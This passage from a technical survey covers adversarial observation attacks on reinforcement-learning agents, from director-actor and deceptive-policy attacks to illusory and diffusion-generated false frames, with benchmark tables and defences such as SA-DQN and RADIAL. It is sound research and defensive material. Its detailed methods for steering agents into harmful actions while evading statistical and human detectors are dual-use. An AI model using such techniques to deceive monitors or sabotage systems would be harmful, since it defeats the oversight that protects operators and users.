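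Neither condition holds in practice. The paper's actor usually takes a single step of the fast gradient sign method. In the four-action example with ε = 0.1, this works when the target is B or C. When the target is D, which is out of reach, the step raises v and the victim chooses B. When the target is A, the victim's own choice, the step lowers v to push down B, the closest rival. Because the step always uses the full budget, it overshoots and the victim chooses C. This failure matters for planning because the strongest attack may require the victim to take its preferred action, as in the first state of the two-state game. An attacker can avoid the problem by leaving the observation unchanged whenever the target is already the greedy action.

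Several smaller steps would give the actor better control. In tests against robustly trained players, the paper uses 30 steps of projected gradient descent and replaces the margin with the cross-entropy on the target action.

Training a director takes about as much play as training a victim. For the deep Q-networks, the director took 5 million frames and the victims took 6 million. In Mountain Car, the director–actor attack reduced the reward to −199.45, while the end-to-end attacker reduced it to −128 in the same number of steps.

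With continuous actions, the director names a target such as a set of motor torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as it can. The paper compared this version with the other attacks on four robots trained with PPO:

| Robot | Numbers in an observation | No attack | Robust Sarsa | End-to-end attacker | Director–actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
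| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attacks did more damage than Robust Sarsa on every robot. The director–actor method's advantage over the end-to-end attacker is largest on Ant, which has the largest observations. This is what one would expect if output size is the end-to-end attacker's main obstacle. The director–actor figures come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, so a single attempt would probably do less damage. On Walker, about a fifth of the 216 parameter settings produced a director–actor attack that cut the reward below 2,000.

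### Imitating a policy trained to lose

An attacker can also do the planning before meeting the victim. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes an attack in two stages. In the first, the attacker trains an ordinary player on the same game with the sign of the reward reversed. This player, called the deceptive policy and written π⁻, controls the game directly and learns to score as badly as possible. In the second stage, the attacker alters each observation to make the victim behave like π⁻, by minimising

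KL( π(·|s + δ) ‖ π⁻(·|s) )

with projected gradient descent. The second stage treats each observation separately, as a one-step attack does, but the targets come from a player that has learned where its actions lead. The attacker can reuse the same deceptive policy against any victim that plays the game with the same actions.

For deep Q-networks, the researchers trained each deceptive policy for 1 million steps, a tenth as many as the victims. They trained five policies and used the one with the median score. The table compares average scores over five episodes with the best result from three one-step attacks. Those attacks used the best-action, worst-action and KL objectives, with one or ten gradient steps.

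| Game | No attack | Random noise | Best one-step objective | Deceptive policy, 1 step | Deceptive policy, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 158 | 194 | 14 |
| Pong | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 134 | 308 | 7 |

The ten-step attack brought all four scores to or near the minimum. With a single gradient step, the deceptive policy was no better than the best one-step objective in Qbert, and in BeamRider it left the victim with more than twice the score. Planning helps little if the attacker cannot make the victim take the planned actions. The budgets were also large enough that random noise of the same size more than halved the scores in Space Invaders and BeamRider. At such budgets, an attacker can probably trigger most actions, and this method works best under those conditions.

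At smaller budgets, the method can do worse than a one-step attack. In the two-state game, the deceptive policy moves to the second state and then takes the reward of 0. If the attacker can make the victim move to the second state but can't make it take the 0, the victim gets 10, whereas a one-step attack would have limited it to 5. The director–actor method would learn to avoid this mistake because its director trains on what the victim does.

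The paper gives an upper limit on the victim's return under its attack, which contains the term

2γC·√(β/2) / (1−γ)².

Here β is the largest KL divergence between the victim under attack and π⁻ in any state, and C measures how much the victim's choices can change π⁻'s expected return. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of C·√(β/2) is 19,800. The limit is therefore informative only if the victim matches π⁻ almost perfectly in every state, and a single state where the attacker fails makes it useless. There may be many such states, since a victim that departs from the plan can reach parts of the game that were absent from π⁻'s training.

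Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, had earlier taken target actions from a separately trained policy. Their attacker trains a deep Q-network on a reward of its choice, which need not be the reverse of the victim's. It also trains a replica of the victim, because it doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights. It then uses the replica to compute each input change, giving the highest Q-value to the action the attacker's policy would choose, and relies on the change having the same effect on the victim.

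This attack takes place while the victim is still learning. The altered observations enter the victim's training data, and the attacker aims to make the victim adopt the attacker's policy. The victim's weights are not fixed, so the Bellman equation for W does not apply. The same method of choosing targets can be used against a finished network, but success at corrupting the learning process is weak evidence of how well a fixed Q-network would follow those targets.

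*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker that plans without a trained policy. The attacker picks a state for the victim to reach and uses a model that predicts future frames to search for a sequence of actions leading there. It alters the current observation to make the victim take the first action, then plans again from wherever the victim ends up. Replanning helps when an attack fails or a prediction is wrong. The attacker must still know in advance which states are bad for the victim.

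### What each method needs

All of these attackers need the true observation at every step of the game. They differ in what else they must know and what they must train beforehand.

| Method | Knowledge of the victim | Access to the game | What the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the equation for W | Reachable actions in every state | All rules and rewards | Nothing |
| Learned attack of Russo and Proutiere | Only the ability to run it | States and rewards during play | A network that outputs an altered input, or a Q-network on hand-made features |
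| End-to-end attacker of Zhang and colleagues | Only the ability to run it | States and rewards during play | A network that outputs an altered input |
| Director–actor | Weights | States and rewards during play | A network that names an action |
| Deceptive policy | Weights | Direct control of a player | A player with the reward reversed |
| Behzadan and Munir | Input format, reward function and a rough idea of how often its target network updates | Direct control of a player, and a view of the victim's play | A player for the attacker's reward and a replica of the victim |

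Someone testing their own Q-network has its weights and can run the game as often as they like, so they can use either the director–actor method or the deceptive policy. An outsider without the weights can use an end-to-end attacker, which works poorly on images, or train a substitute network and hope that the changes transfer to the target.

### When to attack

In the two-state game, the planning attacker alters only one of the two observations, because altering both would do less harm. Timing therefore affects how much harm an attack does, as well as how easily it is noticed. Some attackers keep a one-step objective and add a rule for when to use it.

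Kos and Song's rule, as described earlier, was to alter a frame only when the player's network estimated a high future reward. Lin and colleagues use the victim's preference gap instead,

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s),

and attack only when it exceeds a threshold. For a Q-network, π is the softmax policy. When the gap is small, the victim regards all actions as about equally good, and the attacker saves the effort.

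In the two-state game, the victim's estimated value is 10 in both states, so under a value threshold the attacker alters both observations, leaving the victim with 5, or neither, leaving it with 10. The preference gap does differ between the states. With a softmax temperature of 1, it is 0.987 in the first and 0.9999 in the second. A threshold of 0.99 makes the attacker wait for the second state, which leaves the victim with 0, the same result as full planning. A threshold of 0.5 makes it attack in the first state as well, and the victim stops with 5, so the attacker does more harm here by attacking less often. But this works only because the preference gap happens to be larger in the second state, and only thresholds between 0.987 and 0.9999 separate the two states because the softmax has almost saturated. A higher temperature would widen that range.

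*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that no timing rule can fully make up for a one-step objective that only steers the victim away from its preferred action. In each state, the attacker can choose only between the victim's own action and the action the attack produces. If reaching a harmful state requires a third action, the attacker can't lead the victim there.

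A planning attacker can learn the timing along with everything else. Suppose each altered observation costs the attacker a fee c, in units of reward. The equation for W then becomes

W(s) = min{ E[ r + γ·W(s′) | a*(s) ],  c + min_{a ∈ A(s)} E[ r + γ·W(s′) | a ] },

where the first option is to leave the observation alone and the second is to pay for a change. In the two-state game, any fee below 10 leads to the same plan: do nothing in the first state and attack in the second. In a longer game, a higher fee leaves only the changes that lower the return by more than they cost, so the attacker can trade damage against the number of altered frames without guessing a threshold.

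## Keeping the change small and hard to notice

An attack follows the direction set by its objective, but the limit on the input change caps the harm it can do. In the four-action example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.0125 cannot change the victim's action, whatever the objective. As the budget grows, the attacker can make the victim choose B, then C, then D, and the largest possible loss rises from 0.1 to 4.0.

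Researchers also use the limit as a stand-in for stealth, assuming that a change with a small norm will escape notice. A change can be small under one norm and large under another.

### A little everywhere or a lot in one place

Here are three changes to a single 84 × 84 frame, measured in grey levels out of 255. The ball in the last row is a made-up example, but small bright objects like it are common in Atari games.

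| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every pixel by one level | 1 | 84 | 7,056 |
| Turn one pixel from black to white | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Erase a four-pixel ball that is 100 levels brighter than its background | 100 | 200 | 400 |

A viewer would probably miss the faint change, but a player would notice the missing ball at once. The ℓ1 norm of the missing ball is nevertheless only about one eighteenth that of the faint change. The ℓ∞ norm ranks these two correctly but gives a stray dot a larger value than a missing ball.

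*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests how few pixels an attacker needs to change. The victims are agents trained on six Atari games with four algorithms, including deep Q-networks. The attacker can query the victim but has no access to its gradients, so it uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm maintains ten candidate changes, each a list of pixel positions and values, and ranks them by a margin loss computed from softmax probabilities. It keeps the best fifth and replaces the rest by recombining and mutating candidates. The search stops when the victim's action changes or after 400 evaluations.

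In Breakout, changing one pixel (0.014% of a frame) more than halved the reward of all four kinds of player. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut the deep Q-network's reward from 10,000 to 0. In most games, changing four pixels was enough to make the players fail almost completely. The attacker in these tests altered only the frames in which the victim's softmax policy favoured one action more strongly than average.

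This is surprising under the linear model from earlier, because turning one pixel from black to white shifts the weighted sum as much as moving every pixel by one level only if that pixel's weight is about 28 times the average. So either the victims depend heavily on a few places in the image, or they respond to a large local change in a way that the linear model doesn't capture. Damaging one-pixel changes are probably not scarce, since a search that tries at most 400 of the roughly 1.8 million possible changes to a frame would otherwise rarely succeed.

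Qu and colleagues argue that such restricted attacks are practically imperceptible and easier to carry out physically, for instance with a sticker on a road sign. The pixel count alone doesn't establish either claim. A white dot on Breakout's black background may be easy to see, and they report no test with viewers. One pixel of the shrunken frame also covers about 2.5 × 1.9 pixels on the original screen.

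### Rounding to 8 bits

Rounding an image to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a grey level, which is 1/510 ≈ 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues used a budget of 0.001, as did Kos and Song. If a frame altered by that amount is converted to 8 bits before it reaches the network, every pixel returns to its original value and the attack has no effect. At a budget of 0.002, just above the threshold, rounding nearly doubles the change, to a full grey level.

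These very faint attacks therefore assume that the attacker can write fractional numbers into the network's input after digitisation. An attacker could do this by taking over the program that feeds the network, but not by altering the picture on a screen, because screen images consist of whole-number levels. The experiments show that the networks are extremely sensitive, but not that an attacker could exploit this from outside the computer.

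A camera is a less clear case, because the light it measures usually falls between two levels. A shift of a quarter of a level before digitisation would raise about a quarter of the pixels to the next level and leave the others unchanged, so the average effect on a linear score would remain. But the attacker would have to control the light reaching every pixel to within a fraction of a level, and none of these experiments tested that.

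Setting the budget to a whole number of pixel levels avoids the problem with rounding. With the limit of 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues use, a single step of the fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by exactly one level. Projected gradient descent may end on fractions of a level, but rounding them cannot push a pixel past a whole-level budget. Qu and colleagues allow only whole-level changes, so rounding does not change their attack.

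### One change for every frame

An attacker can save computation by preparing the change in advance. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, record one normal episode, average the gradient of the best-action objective over its frames and scale the result to the budget:

η = ε·sign(Σ_i ∇J(o_i)),

where o_i is the i-th frame. The attacker then adds the same η to every frame of later episodes. For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker scales the summed gradient to a length of 84ε grey levels instead of taking signs, so ε = 1 allows the same ℓ2 length as a one-level change to every pixel.

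A constant change has to be larger than one recomputed for each frame. In Space Invaders, Hussenot and colleagues needed an ℓ2 budget of about ε = 2 to reduce a deep Q-network to random play with a constant change, and about ε = 1 for Rainbow, compared with 0.2 or less for per-frame changes. Constant ℓ∞ changes were ineffective. One likely reason is that the sign step moves every pixel equally, including the many pixels whose gradients nearly cancel over an episode, while the ℓ2 step puts most of the change in pixels whose gradients mostly have the same sign.

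They also made one mask per action, a method later known as CopyCAT. For each action a, the attacker looks for the η that minimises

−log π(a | frames with η added to the newest) + α‖η‖₂²,

averaged over 25 recorded episodes of the victim's play and 25 of the policy that the victim is supposed to imitate. There is no fixed budget, and the second term only discourages large masks. During this training the attacker adds random noise of up to 50 levels to the older frames in the stack, because those frames will carry masks that nobody can predict in advance. During play, the attacker only has to choose an action and add its mask.

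When Rainbow chose the actions, more than 95% of the deep Q-network's moves matched Rainbow's, and its scores rose to Rainbow's level. But the masks are visible. One from Space Invaders changes some pixels by up to 75 levels and has an ℓ2 length of 353, over four times the length of a mask that changes every pixel by one level. Hussenot and colleagues say the masks would not affect a human player because the changes are close to zero over most of the frame, but they show only example images and report no tests with players.

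A single constant mask is hard to find by comparing neighbouring frames, because subtracting one frame from the next cancels it. Averaging many frames blurs out the moving objects but keeps the mask, so a defender who knows the average of unaltered frames can subtract it to see the mask.

### What a per-frame limit leaves out

The usual budget, ε, limits the change to each input separately. Consecutive Atari stacks share three frames, so an attacker who alters each stack separately produces several versions of the same frame. Each version stays within ε of the original, but two versions can differ from each other by up to 2ε. Without an attack the shared frames are identical, so a defender can detect the attack by checking whether they match, however small ε is. Altering only the newest frame, as Hussenot and colleagues do, avoids this.

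A per-frame limit also does not account for the victim's previous action. If a Pong player presses "up" and the next frame shows its paddle lower down, that frame contradicts the action, even if each frame looks normal on its own. Only changes larger than one grey level can create this contradiction.

Some detectors look for inconsistencies over time. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on normal sequences of observations from simulated robots. The network reconstructs each observation from the ones before it, and the detector raises an alarm if any entry differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The threshold has to be above the network's ordinary errors to avoid constant false alarms, so a change much smaller than those errors will often pass. A small norm budget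 therefore helps an attack evade this kind of detector to some extent. Larger changes can also pass if they look like normal observations, but these can't be identified from their norm.

### Limiting the statistical evidence

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit detectability itself. Let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the victim sees and does in an episode without an attack, and ρ_ν the same distribution under the attack ν. The attacker minimises the victim's return subject to

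KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ h.

The KL divergence limits every possible detector. If a detector raises a false alarm in a fraction f of normal episodes and catches a fraction p of attacked ones, then

f·log(f/p) + (1 − f)·log((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν).

With f = 3% and h = 0.01, no detector can catch more than about 6% of attacked episodes. But the divergences of independent episodes add, so a defender who judges 100 episodes together faces a total divergence of up to 1, and the highest possible detection rate rises to about 69%. At h = 0, a detector raises the alarm equally often with and without an attack, however long it watches. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

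The smallest example of an illusory attack has one decision and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim earns 1 on average if it sees the true state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees the rarer state two thirds of the time, so the attack can be detected over repeated episodes. The perfect illusory attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the common one. The victim then sees the rarer state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, and earns 1/6 on average, so the attacker does five sixths of the possible damage while remaining undetectable.

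This limit and a norm can rank the same attacks in opposite order. Suppose an attacker adds a fixed pattern of one grey level per pixel to every frame of Pong. No viewer would notice, but such frames never occur in normal play, so the KL divergence is infinite and an ideal detector would need only one frame to detect the attack. An attacker who instead shows the victim a different but ordinary game of Pong changes many pixels by a large amount, yet the attack may be statistically undetectable.

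To create such a false game, the attacker picks a false starting observation with the right probability and then simulates the environment from there, using the victim's real actions. The false observations respond to everything the victim does, while the true state evolves separately. This requires a simulator and an environment with some randomness. In a game that always starts the same way and has no random events, the victim's actions determine every frame, so any false observation can be detected.

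For attacks that are allowed a little detectability, Franzmeyer and colleagues train the attacker with reinforcement learning and add a penalty λ·(KL − h) to the return that it minimises. They raise λ when the attack exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. (The printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would encourage detectable attacks, so the sign appears to be a misprint.)

They tested this on four control tasks with at most 17 numbers per observation, using a detector set to a 3% false-alarm rate. Norm-limited attacks did more damage, but the detector caught nearly all of them. It seldom caught the illusory attacks, which did more damage than the norm-limited ones when the researchers counted detected episodes as zero damage. Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They flagged norm-limited attacks as suspicious with high accuracy, but flagged illusory attacks about as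 often as normal play. With ten participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people can't tell illusory attacks from normal play.

### Drawing a plausible false frame

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, say that illusory attacks do not scale to images. They replace the simulator with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps to generate an image. They argue that recent defences look strong only because norm-limited attacks barely alter what an image depicts. In a driving scene, the pedestrians stay where they are even when the attack can change every pixel by up to 15 levels, and a defender can remove the added noise.

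Their definitions start from the set of valid frames, which are those the game can actually reach. They call an altered frame realistic if its ℓ2 distance to the nearest valid frame is small. So a norm is still there, but it measures the distance to some possible frame instead of the true one. Three further properties describe the attack:

- It changes the meaning if the nearest valid frame is not the true one.
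- It is history-aligned if the nearest valid frame could follow the frames that the victim has recently seen.
- It is trajectory-faithful if those recent frames stay close to the true ones.

Computing these exactly is impractical, so the attack, called SHIFT, approximates them. The attacker first trains the diffusion model on normal play to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. This training needs no access to the victim. The attacker then generates an altered frame, s̃, in five denoising steps and adjusts the image at each step in two ways. One adjustment moves the image along a gradient that lowers Q(s, a(s̃)). This is the lowest-value objective, constrained by realism instead of a norm budget. The other reduces the image's reconstruction error under an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore normal frames.

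The attack has two versions. In SHIFT-O, the model continues from the true history, so the false frame stays close to the real scene. For example, SHIFT-O can add a car in the road-crossing game Freeway that makes the player wait. In SHIFT-I, the model continues from the frames the victim has already seen, which builds up an imaginary episode. SHIFT-I can show a clear road in Freeway while a real car is about to hit the player.

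An ordinary deep Q-network scores 34.1 in Freeway. Attacking every frame reduced this to 1.2 with SHIFT-O and 12.2 with SHIFT-I, and both reduced a perfect Pong score of 21 to −21. The table shows Freeway results against DP-DQN, a defended Q-network that uses a diffusion model to clean its observations. SSIM measures how similar the altered frame is to the true one, with 1 for identical images. A lower reconstruction error means the frame is more normal, as measured by the autoencoder.

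| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-action objective, 1 level | 30.2 | 3.7% | 3.45 | 0.997 |
| Best-action objective, 15 levels | 29.4 | 7.3% | 5.35 | 0.656 |
| Director–actor, 1 level | 30.8 | 6.5% | 3.47 | 0.996 |
| Director–actor, 15 levels | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 0.589 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.824 |
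| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.990 |

Raising the norm budget from 1 level to 15 hardly lowered the agent's score but made the frames look much worse. Both versions of SHIFT did more damage than any norm-limited attack. Rotating the image changed more actions than SHIFT-O but did less damage, presumably because rotation, unlike SHIFT-O, isn't designed to cause low-value actions.

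The evidence for stealth is weaker than the evidence for damage. The reconstruction error comes from the same autoencoder that the attacker uses to improve the frames, so a low error is partly a result of the method. SSIM can be close to 1 even if a car has disappeared, because most of the road stays the same. Sun and colleagues measure history alignment by how far brightness moves between consecutive frames. That distance would be about the same whether a paddle moved the right way or the wrong way. On this measure, SHIFT is no better than the one-level attacks. Sun and colleagues did not test whether human viewers notice the changes.

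Their automatic detectors don't clearly separate SHIFT from the faintest norm-limited attacks either. Two detectors that track differences between consecutive frames caught all the 15-level attacks but missed SHIFT, the one-level director–actor attack and the rotation. A third detector, which looks for images made by diffusion models, recognised 97.6% of ordinary generated Pong frames but less than 4% of SHIFT's. Its training data included no examples from SHIFT, and a defender who added some might do better.

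The victims received single frames rather than the stack of four that Atari players usually receive, so the attacker never had to keep the frames in a stack consistent with one another. Generating a frame took about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as a ten-step gradient attack. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a player that decides every four frames at normal speed makes three decisions in that time.

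Sun and colleagues also describe a trilemma, in which existing attacks achieve only two of three properties: changed meaning, history alignment and faithfulness to the true trajectory. SHIFT-I gives up faithfulness, and SHIFT-O can break alignment when an object suddenly vanishes. The trilemma is an observation about current methods and doesn't prove that the three properties are incompatible. In a game where cars arrive at random, for example, an attacker could add one small car at the edge of an otherwise true frame and achieve all three, at least for that frame. They leave open whether a better attack can combine the three properties.

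### The case for and against norm limits

Norm limits make attacks comparable, because two objectives with the same ε choose from the same set of altered frames. If the searches are equally good, a difference in damage comes from the objective. SHIFT has no equivalent setting. Its strength depends on a number that controls how far the attacker pushes the image towards harmful actions. Sun and colleagues set this number between 0.5 and 6, depending on the game and the defence. In Pong they used 3.5 against some victims and 2 against others.

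A norm limit also makes it possible to prove that no permitted change alters the victim's action. In the four-action example, no change smaller than 0.0125 can make the victim choose an action other than A, whatever objective the attacker optimises. For a real network, the output bounds described earlier can prove the same for a given frame if the greedy action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound. This calculation relies on the permitted set having a simple shape, which the set of valid frames lacks. Sun and colleagues call the set of valid frames typically unknown and hard to estimate.

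A proof or a good score under a norm limit covers only changes within that limit, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. DP-DQN kept a score of about 29 under 15-level attacks but fell to 10.6 under SHIFT-I. Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar gap when they only enlarged the budget. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the observations, improved performance under attack by 61% on average at a small budget but by only 15% at a large one.

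The two kinds of limit also test different things. If every pixel changes by one grey level, the ball's position and the right action stay the same, so a victim that chooses a different action has misread an image it could have read correctly. If the attacker erases a pedestrian and fills in a convincing empty road, driving on is a reasonable response to the image, and a human driver with the same view would probably do the same. Better training can fix the first problem but not fully fix the second, because a perfect illusory attack leaves nothing in the observations to learn from. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the sensors and the channel that carries their data.

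## Measured strength on ordinary and robustly trained Q-networks

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compares the objectives on ordinary deep Q-networks in seven Atari games. Each score in the table is an average over 1,000 episodes. Within each game, all attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best action | Best action, momentum | Lowest value | Largest deviation | End-to-end attacker | Director–actor |
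|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
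| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

Every budget here is below half a grey level, and Pong's is a twentieth of a level, so rounding to 8 bits would undo all of these attacks. The largest budget is five times the smallest, so a bigger drop in one game than in another doesn't mean the network is weaker there.

The best-action objective did more damage than the lowest-value objective in six of the seven games, and more than the largest-deviation objective in all seven. In Pong, the victim lost by 10 points on average under the best-action attack but won by 14 and 15 under the other two. The best-action attack was stronger even though it took one gradient step per frame and the other two took ten. Ten steps with momentum made it stronger still in six games, usually by a small amount.

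The closest result is in Alien, where the best-action attack left the agent with 819 points and the largest-deviation attack left it with 869. That difference is nearly three standard errors, so luck in individual episodes probably doesn't explain it. The attacks could still rank differently on another network trained on the same game.

RoadRunner is the exception, with a much lower score under the lowest-value attack. The average score is 5,765 and the standard deviation is 12,331, more than twice the average. Since scores cannot fall below zero, the attack must have reduced the score to almost nothing in many episodes and barely changed it in others.

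### Why the best-action objective may do well at tiny budgets

One possible explanation is that the lowest-value attack in this comparison aims to make the network choose the worst action, which is often impossible at such small budgets. The pixel changes that raise that action's score may not help any other action overtake the greedy one. The best-action attack pushes the network towards whichever actions already score close to the greedy one.

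The scores alone cannot confirm this hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that the victim's estimates for bad actions are wrong, as discussed earlier. Recording how often the victim takes the target action, and repeating the comparison at larger budgets, could separate the two explanations. If the target action is often out of reach at small budgets, the lowest-value attack should catch up as the budget grows.

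The director–actor method reduced the victim's average score the most in every game, reaching the lowest possible score in Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham. In Seaquest, its advantage over the momentum attack is within the noise. Its attacker trained for 5 million frames on each game, while the one-step attacks needed no training.

The same paper attacked players trained with A2C, a method whose network outputs action probabilities. The best-action objective again beat the largest-deviation objective in five of six games. In Seaquest, largest deviation was stronger, leaving the player with 46 points compared with 356 under best action, so which objective is stronger can depend on the player attacked, even within one game.

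### Are Q-networks more fragile than classifiers?

In the Pong test described earlier, an attacker with a budget of 0.005 could make the Q-network take any randomly chosen action, but succeeded on only 15% of attempts against an image classifier. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* gives two reasons for this difference, the main one being the training loss. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a classifier raises the correct label's score further above the others. A Q-network learns to predict values, so if two actions are worth almost the same, accurate training puts their scores close together.

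The argument needs an assumption about how fast the scores change. Suppose a change of size ε moves any action's score by at most L·ε. The greedy action is then safe as long as its lead exceeds 2Lε, so the smallest change that can alter the decision is at least

lead / (2L).

The paper assumes that L is similar for the two networks. Without that assumption, small leads don't show that a network's decisions are fragile, because multiplying all its outputs by ten makes both the lead and L ten times larger without changing how fragile the decisions are.

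The other proposed reason is that deep Q-networks are small compared with modern image classifiers. Size may matter in general, but it can't explain the gap between 15% and 100%, because the classifier in that test had a similar architecture.

The Q-network's input is also larger than the classifier's. A stack of Atari frames contains 28,224 numbers, while a photograph from CIFAR-10, the classifier's dataset, contains 3,072. In the linear model from earlier, a larger input lets an attacker with the same ℓ∞ budget change the output more.

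The A2C players allow a rough check on whether the training loss makes Q-networks vulnerable, since their action scores do not come from predicting values. Under the best-action attack in Tutankham, the Q-network lost 87% of its score at a budget of 0.00075, while the A2C player lost 46% at 0.001. Alien and Pong show the same pattern, which supports this explanation. But A2C players also failed at budgets far below the 0.005 that the classifier mostly withstood, so value prediction is at most part of the cause. The comparison is also imperfect because the A2C network shares its convolutional layers with an output that does predict values, and because the player samples its actions from the output probabilities.

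The 100% success rate also overstates the harm an attacker can do, because many of the forced actions in Pong duplicate the greedy action or are nearly as good.

### Putting the attack inside training

A defender can use the same objectives to train a more robust network. For each training frame, they look for the permitted change that does the most harm according to one of these objectives, then adjust the weights so that this change has little effect. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides such methods into attack-driven ones, which train the agent on attacked episodes, and regularisation-based ones, which add a penalty to the ordinary training loss.

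Adding attacked frames to the training data worked poorly on early Q-networks. Zhang and colleagues report that it often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. When Behzadan and Munir tried it earlier, the Pong score under attack rose only from −21 to −5.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to attacks of fixed strength. In their example, an agent must cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from a strong attack on open ground and learn from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing. They propose limiting the attack in each state so that the agent can still achieve a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal return. If the best possible return is 10 without an attack and 0 under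 the worst one, α = 0.3 means that an agent adapted to the attack can still earn at least 3.

A player's robustness also depends on which attack it was trained against. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* trained A2C players on BankHeist against different attackers, then tested them with the director–actor method at one grey level. The ordinary player scored 436. Training against the largest-deviation attack raised this to 529, against the best-action attack to 704, and against the director–actor attack to 862. All three lowered the score without an attack, from 1,228 to 743, 948 and 1,076 respectively.

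### SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues took the regularisation route for Q-networks. Their method, SA-DQN, adds the penalty

Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} [ max_{a ≠ a*} Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where a* is the greedy action on the unaltered frame s and c is a small constant. The expression in square brackets is the margin loss from earlier, so the inner step is a best-action attack. Training then lowers the margin that the attack achieved. Once every rival trails the greedy action by at least c on the worst permitted input, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

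The defender can estimate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent or bound it with a convex relaxation. Projected gradient descent searches for a harmful input but may miss a worse one, so it can underestimate the maximum. A convex relaxation computes an upper bound without searching, so lowering that bound also limits the harm from any input change a search might miss.

Such a limit can be loose because separate intervals for each action ignore the links between the actions' scores. In the earlier four-action example with ε = 0.1, the intervals allow B to beat A by up to 4.7, but an attacker can achieve a margin of at most 0.7.

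### RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* builds its defence, RADIAL, on these intervals. The total loss is a weighted average of the ordinary Q-learning loss and a penalty on overlapping intervals. Let a be the action taken and y another action. Write Q̄ and Q̲ for the upper and lower ends of an interval. The penalty is

Σ_y D(y)·max(0, Q̄(s, y) − Q̲(s, a) + ½·D(y)),  with D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)).

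If the intervals don't overlap, no permitted change can raise y's Q-value above a's. The term ½·D(y) encourages some extra distance between them. The factor D(y) in front makes the penalty for overlap large when y is much worse than a, and close to zero when the two are about equally good. RADIAL therefore accounts for how bad a wrong action is, as the lowest-value objective does, while the SA-DQN penalty treats all wrong actions alike. Training holds D(y) constant when computing gradients, so it can't reduce the penalty by pulling all the Q-values together.

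RADIAL uses a duelling network, which outputs a value for the state and a separate advantage for each action and adds them to get Q-values. The state's value does not affect which action wins, so RADIAL computes intervals only for the advantages. The effect on the four-action example is large if u influences only the state's value:

| Rival of A | D | Penalty, intervals on whole Q-values | Penalty, intervals on advantages |
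|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| C | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 4.0 | 16 | 0 |

With intervals on whole Q-values, three quarters of the penalty comes from action D, which no attacker can trigger at this budget. Using intervals on advantages instead removes that part, and most of the remaining penalty comes from C, the most harmful action an attacker can trigger.

### WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN

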